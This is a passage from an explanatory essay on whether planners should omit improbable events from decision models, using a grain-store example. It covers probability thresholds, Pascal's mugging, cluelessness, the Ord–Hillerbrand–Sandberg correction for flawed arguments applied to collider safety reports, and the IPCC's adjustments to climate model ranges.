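There may be good reasons both for and against a public reserve. It might, for example, lead farmers to stop keeping their own reserves, or merchants to let foreign supply routes lapse. The planner would then face complex cluelessness, which gives no special reason to choose the option that does best in the model. Greaves explores representing such a person's beliefs with a set of probability assignments instead of one. If some members of the set favour the reserve and others the lean system, the most permissive rule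 she considers allows either choice. She also points out that people face the same problem when taking a job or raising taxes, and that most live with some arbitrariness in such choices. So complex cluelessness need not paralyse the region, but it does not justify the lean system. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. If so, the planner cannot safely assume that even the paired stories cancel out.

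### Probabilities too small to count

A planner can admit that unmodelled events would favour the store and still leave them out as too improbable. The idea that a low enough probability should count as zero goes back at least to the Comte de Buffon in the eighteenth century. Condorcet put the threshold at about 1 in 100,000 and the mathematician Émile Borel at about 1 in a million. Among recent philosophers, Nicholas Smith defended the idea in 2014, and Bradley Monton followed in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. Monton's threshold is far lower than Borel's, at 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, or 1 in 2 quadrillion.

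One of Monton's reasons is the St Petersburg game. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays the player 2 dollars if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible length of game adds one dollar to the expected prize (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), and there is no longest game. A player who maximises expected money should therefore pay any price to play, although most games end within two tosses. The price becomes sensible if the player ignores every length of game with a probability below some threshold. It is 16 dollars with Condorcet's threshold, 19 with Borel's and 50 with Monton's. The highest of these prices is only about three times the lowest, although the thresholds differ by a factor of 20 billion.

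*An epistemic defense of rounding down*, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, argues that evidence is often too imprecise to determine a very small probability. A planner may have reason to think an event very unlikely but none for choosing between one in a billion and one in a trillion. If the planner picks a figure anyway and multiplies it by an enormous value, the result depends almost entirely on that arbitrary choice. It may be more honest to round the probability down to zero and maximise expected value over the remaining outcomes.

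It is less clear that planners need a threshold for ordinary omissions. On the assumptions most favourable to storing food, a harmful supernova had a chance of about 1 in 10 million over 50 years. That is below Condorcet's threshold and Borel's, but about 200 million times above Monton's, so a planner who used Monton's would have to include the supernova in the table. Including it would not change the decision, because its chance is still some 25,000 times below the break-even probability. The planner could therefore dismiss the supernova by making that comparison, without using a threshold.

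Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that thresholds have no place in a theory of how people should choose. They start from the difficulty of saying where the line should fall. Martin Peterson, a philosopher whose 2002 paper they build on, had already rejected three proposals. The first would ignore an artificial risk no greater than the natural risk of the same kind, but some natural risks, such as radon gas, are not negligible. The second would ignore harm that nobody could later detect, but the same harm can be detectable in one case and not in another. Sven Ove Hansson gives the example of chemicals that each add half a percentage point to the chance of death. If the earlier chance was close to zero, doctors can identify the victims, but if it was 10 per cent, the extra deaths disappear into the normal variation. The third would ignore any risk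 below a fixed number, which is arbitrary because nobody can explain why a risk of 1 in a million is negligible but one very slightly larger is not.

Peterson settled for a vague limit, and thought nobody doubts that a lifetime risk of 1 in a trillion is negligible. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that whether it is negligible depends on how many people bear it. In an imaginary population of 10²⁰, this risk would kill 100 million people.

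If the threshold must vary with the number of people affected, someone has to decide which people to count. Suppose a chemical gives each person a 1-in-a-million chance of dying, in a country of 10 million people who live in 10,000 towns of 1,000. The chance that a given town will lose even one resident is about 1 in 1,000, so every council may decide to ignore the risk, yet about ten people will die across the country. Since a sure death is not negligible, Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that a threshold applied town by town gives the wrong answer. But applying it to the whole population means considering everyone the chemical will ever reach and the other chemicals people will introduce later. No regulator has that information, and trying to gather it would remove the main attraction of a threshold, which is that it saves effort.

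They also give an example in which ignoring a small risk is a mistake at any scale. An analyst must rank two playground paints on health alone. The paints are identical except that one contains a chemical that can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the chance that such a child will visit the playground is below the threshold, the analyst must rank the paints as equal, although the one without the chemical is at least as good in every state and better in some. A planner who compared costs would choose the safer paint if it cost no more. The risk researchers Aven and Seif have defended thresholds as useful for handling risk in practice, and Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) answered them in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*

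The way a planner describes an event can also push it below the threshold, as happened with the volcanoes divided by decade. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a machine that picks a whole number at random between −1 and some large number *N* and pays the player that many dollars, so the player can lose at most one dollar. If *N* is 2 million, the expected gain is about a million dollars. Yet each number has a chance of less than 1 in 2 million, so a player who ignores every outcome less likely than 1 in a million has nothing left to consider. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, likewise objects that people who ignore improbable states will act differently depending on how the world is described. They will also be indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one if both fall below the threshold.

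The obvious fix is to merge similar outcomes before applying the threshold, as *Some thoughts on fanaticism* proposes for payoffs on a continuous scale. This works for Pruss's game, because the merged outcome "more than 1,000 dollars" is very likely. But a planner who merges the causes of crop failure has to estimate the probability of the whole class, and the threshold was meant to make that estimate unnecessary.

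*Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (Smith 2022) replaces the probability threshold with one based on how abnormal an event would be. A particular ticket winning a fair lottery is very improbable but not abnormal, since some ticket has to win. Dividing an event into parts makes each part less probable but not more abnormal, so this version has a better answer to the splitting problem. *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (Lundgren and Stefánsson 2023) raises three objections to the theory, and Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* responds to them and suggests modifications. The theory is little help to a planner who wants to ignore everything outside her model, because an event can be missing from a model simply because nobody thought of it, which does not make it abnormal.

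### The cost of having no threshold

Monton's other reason for a threshold is a problem called Pascal's mugging. Suppose a stranger tells the region's council that unless it builds the store, he will use powers unknown to science to cause a loss of 10³⁰ units. The council thinks there is a 1 in 10²⁰ chance that he is telling the truth. The expected loss from ignoring him is 10¹⁰ units, and the store costs 2. If the council lowers its estimate, he can name a larger loss. Unless the estimate falls as fast as the loss he names rises, a council that maximises expected utility has to obey anyone who names a large enough loss. With a threshold, the council can ignore him because the chance that he is telling the truth is too small to count.

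The council could also put a limit on value. *Expected Value Fanaticism*, an overview of the debate, discusses bounded utilities as well as discounting. In the grain-store table, values run from −10,000 to 100, so no option can beat another by more than 10,100 units. A precaution that gives up 2 units of value is never worth taking for an event with a probability below 2 / (2 + 10,100), or about 1 in 5,000. The mugger cannot threaten anything worse than −10,000. The council does not have to choose the probability threshold separately, because it follows from the values in the table and what the precaution gives up.

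*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, by Beckstead and Thomas, shows that every way of refusing the mugger has an unwelcome consequence. Imagine a sure prize followed by a series of gambles, each with a 1 per cent lower chance of winning than the last (99 per cent, then about 98, then about 97) but a vastly larger prize. It seems reasonable to accept each exchange, because a slightly smaller chance of a far better result looks like an improvement. After 1,375 exchanges, the chance of winning anything is less than 1 in a million. Anyone who accepts every exchange must prefer this last gamble to the sure prize, provided they also accept transitivity, which requires an option that beats B to beat everything that B beats. Beckstead and Thomas call theories with this result reckless. They call a theory timid if it refuses one of the exchanges however large the next prize is.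 The only other option is to reject transitivity.

A theory is timid if it sets a probability threshold or limits value. Beckstead and Thomas also describe negative versions of recklessness and timidity, which concern bad outcomes. Timidity is especially awkward for a planner concerned with catastrophes. Suppose the planner ignores risks below 1 in a million. One plan carries a risk of crop failure just above that threshold, and another carries a risk just below it of a disaster that would kill everyone. The planner must choose the second plan.

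In *Summary*, a short account of the paper, Francis says it would be unreasonably timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper to avoid being killed by a car on the way to the shops. It would be reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party because a lottery ticket might win. People easily avoid both faults. The paradox arises only at extreme probabilities and values, and the grain-store decision is far from those extremes. The council can refuse the mugger by any of these methods and still take account of a 1 per cent chance that the harvest will fail. Pascal's mugging is a reason to be suspicious of tiny probabilities attached to enormous values, but most unmodelled events are not of that kind.

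### Probabilities without evidence

The figure of 1 per cent is open to challenge, since nothing in the grain-store example supports it. In December 2025 the philosopher David Thorstad objected to the use of such figures in arguments for longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future should often decide what we do now. Many longtermists rely on the "time of perils" hypothesis. In its strong form, this holds that the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster is very high this century, perhaps 10 to 20 per cent, that it will fall to a ten-thousandth of that or less within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low for a million years or more. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is implausible to begin with and that nobody has offered enough evidence for it. Some defenders reply that it needs only a modest probability, say 1 per cent, because the stakes would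 be so high, a move Thorstad calls the nontrivial probability gambit.

Thorstad's main objection is that anyone can invent a scenario with enormous stakes. His example is a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. He would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. People can make countless strong claims about the distant future, most of which are incompatible with one another. The probabilities of claims that exclude each other cannot add up to more than 1, so 1,000 such claims have an average probability of at most 0.1 per cent. A very low probability is therefore the normal starting point for a claim of this kind, and anyone who wants a higher one should argue for it.

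Repeating the move also quickly lowers the probability of the conclusion. If a conclusion needs several independent claims to be true, and each is given a probability of 1 per cent, every additional claim divides their joint probability by 100. With eight such claims it is 10⁻¹⁶, which is below even Monton's threshold.

Richard Yetter Chappell, one of the philosophers Thorstad criticised, replied that Thorstad had misread him. He had used 1 per cent as an illustration, without arguing that the hypothesis deserved that figure. His point was that if a planner is 99 per cent confident in a model with low stakes and gives 1 per cent to a model with extremely high stakes, the second may still contribute most of the expected value. The planner can set the second model aside only if its probability is negligible or some opposite possibility balances it. Chappell thought that an earlier paper by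 Thorstad had moved too quickly from "probably false" to a conclusion about what matters.

Chappell replied to the argument about the burden of proof that people disagree about what is implausible to begin with, and neither side may treat its own starting point as the default. Someone who refuses to estimate the probability of a possibility in effect gives it no weight. A planner may know that zero is the wrong figure without knowing the right one. People also insure their houses against fire, even though a fire is unlikely.

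Both of them are partly right. In the grain store example, leaving crop failure out of the table leads to the same choice as giving it a probability below 1 in 401, and the planner has no more evidence for a probability that low than for 1 per cent. Thorstad's demand for evidence therefore applies to the omission as well as to the estimate. But he is right that high stakes alone are not evidence for a claim, and that naming new catastrophes does not make any of them more likely.

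His argument is also much stronger against some possibilities than others. The time of perils hypothesis requires several claims to all be true, so every added claim lowers its probability. But "something outside the model ruins the harvest" is true if any one of many causes occurs, so every added cause can only raise its probability. A tiny default probability suits a long, detailed story about the next million years, but not a broad class of events that includes things known to have happened, such as wars and volcanic eruptions. For such a class, the planner can look for a record of past failures, although any list of causes she draws up will omit events nobody has thought of.

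### The price of preparing

Every precaution uses resources, and a region could take any number of them. In the example, fifty precautions at 2 units each would use up all 100 units that ordinary years are worth. Attention is limited too, so an official who spends a month on exotic disasters has a month less for drought, which will certainly come.

*Robust Stochastic Optimization with Rare-Event Modeling* (Caunhye and Alem, 2021) gives some measure of the downside that excessive caution can have in disaster relief. It studies where to place emergency shelters in the mountains of Rio de Janeiro state, Brazil, using records of the people affected by floods and landslides in 20 municipalities for 18 years between 2000 and 2018. The years that stood out were 2011, when the region had the worst weather disaster in Brazilian history, and 2016, when it had 790 separate floods and landslides in January.

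Planners in this situation do not know the probability of each kind of year. In a common method, robust optimisation, they take a range of probabilities and pick the plan that does best on average under the worst of them. The worst probabilities tend to be those that give a huge disaster too much weight, so Caunhye and Alem set a separate limit on how probable the rare disasters could be, using the Poisson distribution, a standard description of how often rare events occur. They prepared each plan on 750 invented scenarios, 25 of them rare disasters, and then tested it on the 18 real years under 1,000 random sets of probabilities. They scored each plan by the number of people left without shelter, weighted so that poorer areas counted for more.

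| Planning method | Average unmet need |
| --- | --- |
| Separate limit on rare disasters, plus a penalty for unlikely probabilities | 6,122 |
| Separate limit on rare disasters | 6,127 |
| Uncertain probabilities, no separate limit | 6,158 |
| One fixed set of probabilities | 6,178 |
| Two methods that allow for every outcome within a wide range | 7,586 and 8,122 |

The 2011 disaster affected 180,000 people in the town of Nova Friburgo, so the plan without a separate limit put more shelter there. The best plans, which had a limit, moved some of that capacity elsewhere and put more in Cachoeiras de Macacu, which the two great disasters had touched only lightly but which had suffered badly in 2005 and 2009. Caunhye and Alem call the first plan's mistake "overplanning". The most cautious methods made this mistake most severely, placing large amounts of shelter in municipalities that rarely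 have disasters but that the 2011 floods had hit hard.

The best plan reduced unmet need by 19 and 25 per cent compared with the two most cautious methods, but by only 0.6 per cent compared with the ordinary robust method. Even that small lead may partly reflect the study's design, because Caunhye and Alem chose the range of probabilities their method allows for by seeing which value did best in testing. They also fixed the total shelter at half the number of people affected in the worst ordinary disaster. No plan could therefore have coped with 2011, and the study compared ways to place a limited supply, not whether to buy more.

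The study is good evidence that planners can give a rare catastrophe too much weight, but it does not support leaving one out, since both winning plans included rare disasters at a low probability. Both disasters were in the records before planning began, so the study is not evidence about how to treat an event that nobody has thought of. For the grain store, it implies that the region should not build as though the harvest were certain to fail. Comparing the probability of a failed harvest with the break-even probability already prevents that mistake.

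### Waiting to learn

A planner who works only with her model can still revise it. When something unexpected happens, she can add it to the model and choose again, much as Binmore thinks a sensible person in a large world would. On this view, the region should stay lean for now and build the store if a crop failure shows that it needs one.

Waiting until after the first crop failure to build a store does not change the break-even point. Suppose the chance of failure is the same in every 50-year period. The region saves 2 units in each quiet period before the first failure, then loses the 800 units that a store would have saved. Waiting is worthwhile only if the region can expect more than 400 quiet periods, or 20,000 years, before that failure. Building the store afterwards protects the region from a second failure, but planning to do so does not justify going without one before the first.

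Waiting to prepare makes sense when a warning comes before the harm. A supernova's cosmic rays would arrive centuries or more after its light, so a region would have plenty of time to prepare for them. But its X-rays would arrive too soon after the light for a region to grow and store years of grain. Small droughts often give a weaker warning of severe ones, because they are much more common and expose the same weaknesses.

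Some hazards give no useful warning. Caunhye and Alem recall that the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 devastated coasts that had gone 200 years or more without one. Earthquakes off Java in 2006 and the Mentawai Islands in 2010 then caused two more tsunamis in the region, killing thousands of people. Anyone who revised their plans after 2004 could use what they had learned, but the revision came too late for those killed in 2004. In the grain-store example, a value of −1,000 could stand for a hard decade from which the region recovers or for a famine that leaves no council to revise the plan.

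## The case for adding the chance that the model is wrong

A planner who waits for a crop failure before correcting her model may correct it too late. She can instead adjust its probabilities in advance to allow for the chance that the argument behind them is wrong, and still choose the option with the highest expected utility.

### From the experts' figure to the planner's

Suppose scientists estimate the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a planner would be naive to adopt this figure as it stands. It is the probability of the catastrophe if the scientists' argument is sound, and they may have made a mistake. Among a billion arguments that seemed sound, many would have hidden flaws, so the chance that this one is flawed may be much larger than one in a billion.

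Let X stand for "the catastrophe occurs" and A for "the argument is sound". The catastrophe can occur when the argument is sound or when it is flawed, and these cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add up:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not-A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying this rule to each term gives

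P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)

where the upright bar means "given". The scientists supply only P(X | A). The planner has to estimate the chance of a flaw and the chance of catastrophe if there is one.

Ord and colleagues suppose that an argument that looks very solid has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens is then just under one in a billion, and the chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the scientists' figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been flawed.

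A proof that an event X is impossible needs the same correction. The proof makes P(X | A) zero, but P(X) is still above zero if the proof might be wrong and X could then occur.

For most everyday risks the correction is too small to matter. An extra chance of 1 in 100,000 turns an estimate of 10 per cent into 10.001 per cent, but it doubles an estimate of 0.001 per cent. The stakes also have to be high for the correction to matter. An extra one-in-a-million chance is worth investigating if the event would kill a billion people, but not if it is a house fire.

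P(X | not-A) is usually the hardest term to estimate. It is roughly the probability the planner would assign to the catastrophe if she learned that the argument had a serious flaw but not what the flaw was. This probability need not be high, since people sometimes reach true conclusions by bad arguments.

### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues use retraction rates to estimate roughly how often scientific arguments fail. In MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research, about 6 in 100,000 papers were retracted. One statistical study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most retractions between 1982 and 2002 followed honest errors, not misconduct. Ord and colleagues treat these rates as a lower limit because many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. They acknowledge, however, that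 the hard sciences may make fewer errors than applied fields.

A planner can do better by examining the parts of an argument separately. Ord and colleagues divide it into theory, model and calculation. To estimate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer might take Newton's mechanics as the theory. The model applies the theory to this asteroid, using its measured position, speed and mass and the astronomer's decisions about whether to include the other planets. The calculation then works out the chance of a collision. The theory and the model need only be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question, rather than exactly true. Newton's mechanics is adequate for many purposes but not for the orbits of electrons.

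If T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate and C that the calculation is correct, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

The last factor, the probability that the arithmetic is correct, is not conditional on the others because Ord and colleagues assume that arithmetic errors are no more likely when the theory or model is bad. With illustrative values of 99.9, 99 and 99 per cent for the three factors, the argument has about a 2 per cent chance of containing a flaw.

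Ord and colleagues found no reliable statistics on calculation errors in risk assessments, so they used figures from hospitals, where people also have strong reasons to get the numbers right. Staff gave the wrong dose in about 1 to 2 per cent of cases. Risk analysts have more time and are probably better at arithmetic, but Ord and colleagues doubt that they are many orders of magnitude better, and suggest a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake in each simple calculation. About 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were wrong, and audits of working spreadsheets found error rates of around 88 per cent. These last two figures probably overstate the chance of a mistake that matters, because few rounding errors overturn a conclusion.

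Some calculation errors appear only in extreme conditions. A bug in a standard search routine in the Java programming language went unnoticed for nine years because it caused failures only on very large lists.

Ord and colleagues have historical cases of errors in models and theories, but no error rates. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model neglected the reactions of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers knew the stakes were high, which suggests that care alone doesn't prevent such mistakes. The astronomers who calculated the lethal distance of a supernova without including its X-rays made the same kind of omission.

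Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth was wrong because the physical theory of his time was incomplete. He calculated how long the planet would have taken to cool and arrived at 20 to 40 million years. His calculation left out the heat that radioactive decay produces inside the Earth. That omission would be a modeling error today, but nobody had discovered radioactivity then, so Kelvin could not have corrected his estimate by checking his parameters or arithmetic.

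### The collider safety reports

Ord and colleagues tested their method on two particle accelerators, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN. Some people feared that the collisions might destroy the Earth, for example by producing a strangelet, a clump of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary matter lacks. A strangelet that was stable, negatively charged and reactive enough could convert the whole planet into the same material. Nobody has established that such matter exists.

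The main reassurance came from cosmic rays. Particles from space, many with more energy than any accelerator can give them, have hit the Moon and the stars for billions of years without destroying them. The comparison is imperfect because debris from a cosmic ray striking something at rest moves fast, while debris from a head-on collision in an accelerator may move slowly and so have more chance to react. In a 1999 paper, Dar, De Rújula and colleagues dealt with this problem by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Any strangelets made in these collisions would slow down, end up in newly forming stars and set off explosions there. From the number of supernovae observed, the team put the risk at less than 2 in a billion for each year that RHIC ran.

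The paper took about 30 steps to reach its risk estimate. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, which is more than a million times the estimated risk. A critic, Adrian Kent, also found that different versions of the paper and Brookhaven's own report misstated the probabilities.

In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a deeper flaw. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because observers would find themselves on a surviving planet even if such disasters were common. By then RHIC had been running for five years on the basis of the faulty argument. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for the bias by using the Earth's age relative to other planets, and concluded that the risk was below 1 in a trillion per year.

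Ord and colleagues cite the episode as proof that experts can miss a flaw in an important safety argument. It also shows why P(X | not-A) may be small. The safety argument was flawed, yet the repaired version gave a limit about 2,000 times lower than the one from 1999. A single case is weak evidence of how often that happens.

The main worry about the LHC was that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Giddings and Mangano (2008) gave three arguments against this, each covering the case in which the previous one fails. First, several physical theories imply that a tiny black hole would evaporate almost at once. Second, if it did not evaporate, cosmic rays would already have made similar black holes. Those could have been harmless while the collider's were dangerous only if black holes quickly lost their electric charge, which current physics makes unlikely. Third, if black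 holes did lose their charge, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars long before those stars reached the ages that astronomers observe.

Ord and colleagues praised this structure but still asked how good the arguments had to be. The destruction of the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the probability of disaster has to be below 1,000 / 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety case has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. Ord and colleagues thought it overconfident to put the figure that low without a substantive argument, and concluded that the safety report should not settle the question.

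This result depends heavily on the limit of 1,000 deaths, which Ord and colleagues chose only for illustration. It also leaves the burden of proof on the physicists. A physicist could reply that a flaw in the safety case would not be enough to create a dangerous black hole, because several speculative claims about nature would also have to be true. Ord and colleagues would accept that as the right kind of argument, but they wanted someone to make it and quantify it. CERN went ahead with the collider, as they had expected. Its safe operation since then is only weak evidence about the risk of a very rare disaster.

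### Why doubt raises a small probability

Doubt about an argument ought to cut both ways, since a flawed estimate may be too high as easily as too low. Ord and colleagues agree that this is true of estimates in general, but not of extremely small ones. Let *p* be the experts' estimate, *f* the chance of a flaw and *q* the chance of catastrophe given a flaw. The formula becomes

P(X) = *p*(1 − *f*) + *qf* = *p* + *f*(*q* − *p*)

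The correction raises the estimate whenever *q* is greater than *p*. When *p* is one in a billion, almost any value someone would give *q* is greater. The correction can also raise such an estimate far more than it can lower it. If *f* is 1 in 1,000, it lowers the estimate by at most a thousandth of its value, when *q* is zero, but if *q* is 1 in 1,000, it makes the estimate about a thousand times larger. The correction usually lowers estimates close to 100 per cent, so someone who claims to be almost certain that a dam will hold should become less certain.

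Another objection is that the doubt never ends, because any argument meant to remove it may itself be flawed. Ord and colleagues reply that doubt can shrink without disappearing. If two independent arguments each have a 1 per cent chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. A planner can stop adding arguments once the chance that all of them are flawed, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if they are, is small enough for the stakes.

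The arguments must actually be independent. If they all rely on a theory that has a 1 in 200 chance of being wrong, the chance that they all fail is at least 1 in 200, however many the planner collects. Giddings and Mangano's case is strong partly because its last step relies on the observed ages of stars rather than on the theory of how black holes evaporate.

Ord and colleagues argue that the method doesn't forbid dropping a pencil, even if nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They reason that nobody knows of any mechanism by which it would, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two possibilities cancel out. Greaves thinks this kind of cancellation is harmless. It works less well for the colliders, because the critics had described how the collisions could cause the disaster, while nobody had described how leaving the machine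 switched off could cause one.

Some very small probabilities are also trustworthy. Ord and colleagues borrow the example of a lottery from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pointed out that nobody could run one without working out chances below one in a million. There may be a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone has rigged the draw, but a player has no reason to think it is rigged in favour of her ticket, so *q* is about as small as *p* and the formula's correction changes almost nothing.

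Finally, Ord and colleagues apply the method to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and planners should take experts' estimates at face value. In the original example, the planner would then give 90 per cent weight to one in a billion and 10 per cent weight to one in a million. The result is about one in 10 million, still a hundred times the experts' figure.

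### Two ways out of model-land

Ord and colleagues had single catastrophes in mind. Thompson and Smith apply the same policy to forecasts in general. They recommend different corrections for weather-like tasks, where forecasts can be compared with outcomes many times, and climate-like tasks, where they can be compared only a few times or not at all.

In a weather-like task, forecasters get out of model-land by repeatedly testing the model on outcomes its builders have not seen. These tests show how good the forecasts are on average and how far ahead they are worth using. Today's weather models could in principle run a year ahead, but their forecast for a given date next year would be less informative than past temperatures for that time of year. A forecaster who knows this can state a forecast's limits when issuing it.

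Thompson and Smith worked with the START Network, a group of humanitarian organisations that has 72 hours after an alert to decide whether to release money and how to spend it. For heatwaves in Pakistan, they found that forecasts were reasonably reliable several days ahead, which left time to protect vulnerable people. For some other hazards, they expect the forecasts to contain almost no useful information. In those cases, the network should decide on social, economic and practical grounds. They see no sense in relying on a misleading forecast just because it is the best one available.

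Share prices show why a model's probabilities need correcting and why a crude correction can fail. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6 per cent. In *When the uncertainty about the model is higher than the uncertainty in the model*, a LessWrong post, Stuart Armstrong calls this a 20-sigma event, meaning a change of 20 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread). He puts its probability at about 10⁻⁵⁰ if daily changes follow the bell-shaped normal curve, but this is a miscalculation, and the curve gives something closer to 10⁻⁸⁹. Doubling or tripling such a tiny probability does not help. Making the curve several times wider does much better. So does the formula of Ord and colleagues, because it adds the chance of a flaw instead of multiplying the model's figure.

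Several readers of Armstrong's post objected that planners should replace a model this bad instead of patching it. One counted about 28 daily changes of more than 4.5 standard deviations in some 24,000 trading days, when the normal curve predicts at most one. By that reader's count, the evidence against the model was already overwhelming in 1922. A wider curve would also get the frequency of ordinary changes wrong. The objectors are right about daily share prices, which, like the weather, provide many outcomes to test a model against. Adding a chance that the model is wrong is most useful when there are too few outcomes to show which better model to use.

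In a climate-like task, the forecaster cannot wait for outcomes to test the model. Thompson and Smith propose using expert judgement about how the model relates to the world, based on how well it reproduces the past and on a frank account of what it leaves out. They answer the objection that this is subjective by noting that people who present a model's output at face value are also judging that the model's structure is perfect.

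Supporters of adding the chance that the model is wrong also do not think planners can avoid judging that chance by extending the model after each surprise. Before 2008, many central banks used economic models with no financial sector, so a banking collapse could not happen in those models. Adding banks afterwards corrects that omission but does not show that nothing else important is missing.

### The IPCC's adjustment

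Their example of a good correction comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The IPCC's 2013 *Summary for Policymakers* uses a large set of climate models to project temperatures for the end of this century. With the highest emissions, 90 per cent of the model results lay between 2.6 and 4.8°C above the 1986–2005 average. The IPCC's experts gave this range a probability of at least 66 per cent ("likely" on the IPCC's scale) instead of 90 per cent, to allow for further uncertainties and different levels of confidence in the models.

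The range stayed the same, but the chance of a result outside it rose from 10 per cent to as much as 34 per cent. If the extra probability falls equally on both sides, the chance of warming above 4.8°C goes from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 6. Thompson and Smith describe this as a first-order change, big enough to affect decisions. Scientists had spent many thousands of hours refining the models and the statistics, but the uncertainty about how well the models match the world was much larger than the uncertainty they had been working to reduce. Some of the experts who made the adjustment had helped to build the models.

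The next full assessment came in 2021. Its chapter *Future Global Climate*, by Lee, Marotzke and colleagues, calls the earlier adjustment straightforward and clear but lists several drawbacks. For example, the adjustment did not use recent observations of natural variability, and it put the models' range for climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) beside a slightly different range based on wider evidence. Lee and colleagues found no generally accepted way to weight the models instead, so by default they kept the old practice of treating the central 90 per cent of model results as a "likely" range. That practice still applies to rainfall over land, among other things.

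For global temperature, the IPCC had enough evidence from outside the models to replace the general allowance. Several teams had checked the new models against the warming observed so far, which narrowed the range of projections. The IPCC averaged these narrower ranges with results from a much simpler climate model based on separate evidence about climate sensitivity. The table gives warming by 2081–2100 relative to 1995–2014. The last column shows the IPCC's "very likely" range, which has a probability of at least 90 per cent.

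| Emissions | Central 90% of model results | Assessed "very likely" range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 0.6–2.0°C | 0.5–1.5°C |
| Intermediate | 1.4–3.0°C | 1.2–2.6°C |
| High | 2.2–4.7°C | 2.0–3.7°C |
| Very high | 2.7–5.7°C | 2.4–4.8°C |

In 2013, the experts had less confidence in the models' range than the models alone would imply. In 2021, they expressed high confidence in a range narrower and lower than the models'. Correcting a model from outside can therefore reduce uncertainty as well as add it, if there is good independent evidence. In this case, most of the reduction came at the hot end. Lee and colleagues still describe futures with warming above these ranges, because they cannot rule out such warming even though they consider it extremely unlikely.

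Unless they state otherwise, Lee and colleagues also base their ranges on the assumption that no major volcano will erupt this century, although they think it likely that at least one will. Such an eruption would cool the Earth for several years and reduce rainfall over land. In the notation of Ord and colleagues, the published ranges are conditional on an assumption that probably won't hold. That may matter little for planning sea walls for 2100, but a region deciding how much grain to store should include the chance of an eruption.

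### The grain store with a corrected estimate

Suppose the region commissions a study of its food supply, and the researchers put the chance of a severe crop failure over the next 50 years at one in a million. The store is worth building only if that chance is above 1 in 401, so the study's estimate is far too low to justify choosing it over the lean system. The council then estimates a 1 per cent chance that the study is seriously flawed. To work out the overall chance of a severe crop failure, it also needs to estimate how likely one is if the study is flawed.

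| Chance of crop failure given a flaw | Total chance of crop failure | Store minus lean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 in 1 million | −2.00 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | −1.92 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | −1.20 |
| 25% | 1 in 400 | +0.01 |
| 30% | 1 in 333 | +0.41 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | +2.01 |

The lean system is better at 10 per cent, and the store is better at 30 per cent. The researchers' own figure hardly matters, because lowering it from one in a million to one in a trillion would leave every total below the first row almost the same. The decision now depends on the figure in the left-hand column, which has the least evidence behind it. Two sensible council members could easily disagree about whether it should be 10 or 30 per cent, and they could not use the study to settle it.

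The most serious objection to the policy is that it distrusts the experts' figure for being too precise, yet relies on a figure that somebody has more or less guessed. Ord and colleagues concede that planners are very unlikely to find accurate values for these terms. They maintain that even crude estimates are enough to change how people should view a risk, and in many cases that is true. A planner can work out how high *q* would have to be to change the decision, then consider whether any reasonable person would put it that high.

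The supernova example shows how well this can work. If the astronomers' argument has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, the store is justified only if the chance of a harvest-ruining supernova in the next 50 years, given a flaw, is about 25 per cent. That is roughly one every 170 years, and people would have noticed supernovae that frequent. The plan can therefore leave out supernovae even after the correction, without an exact value for *q*.

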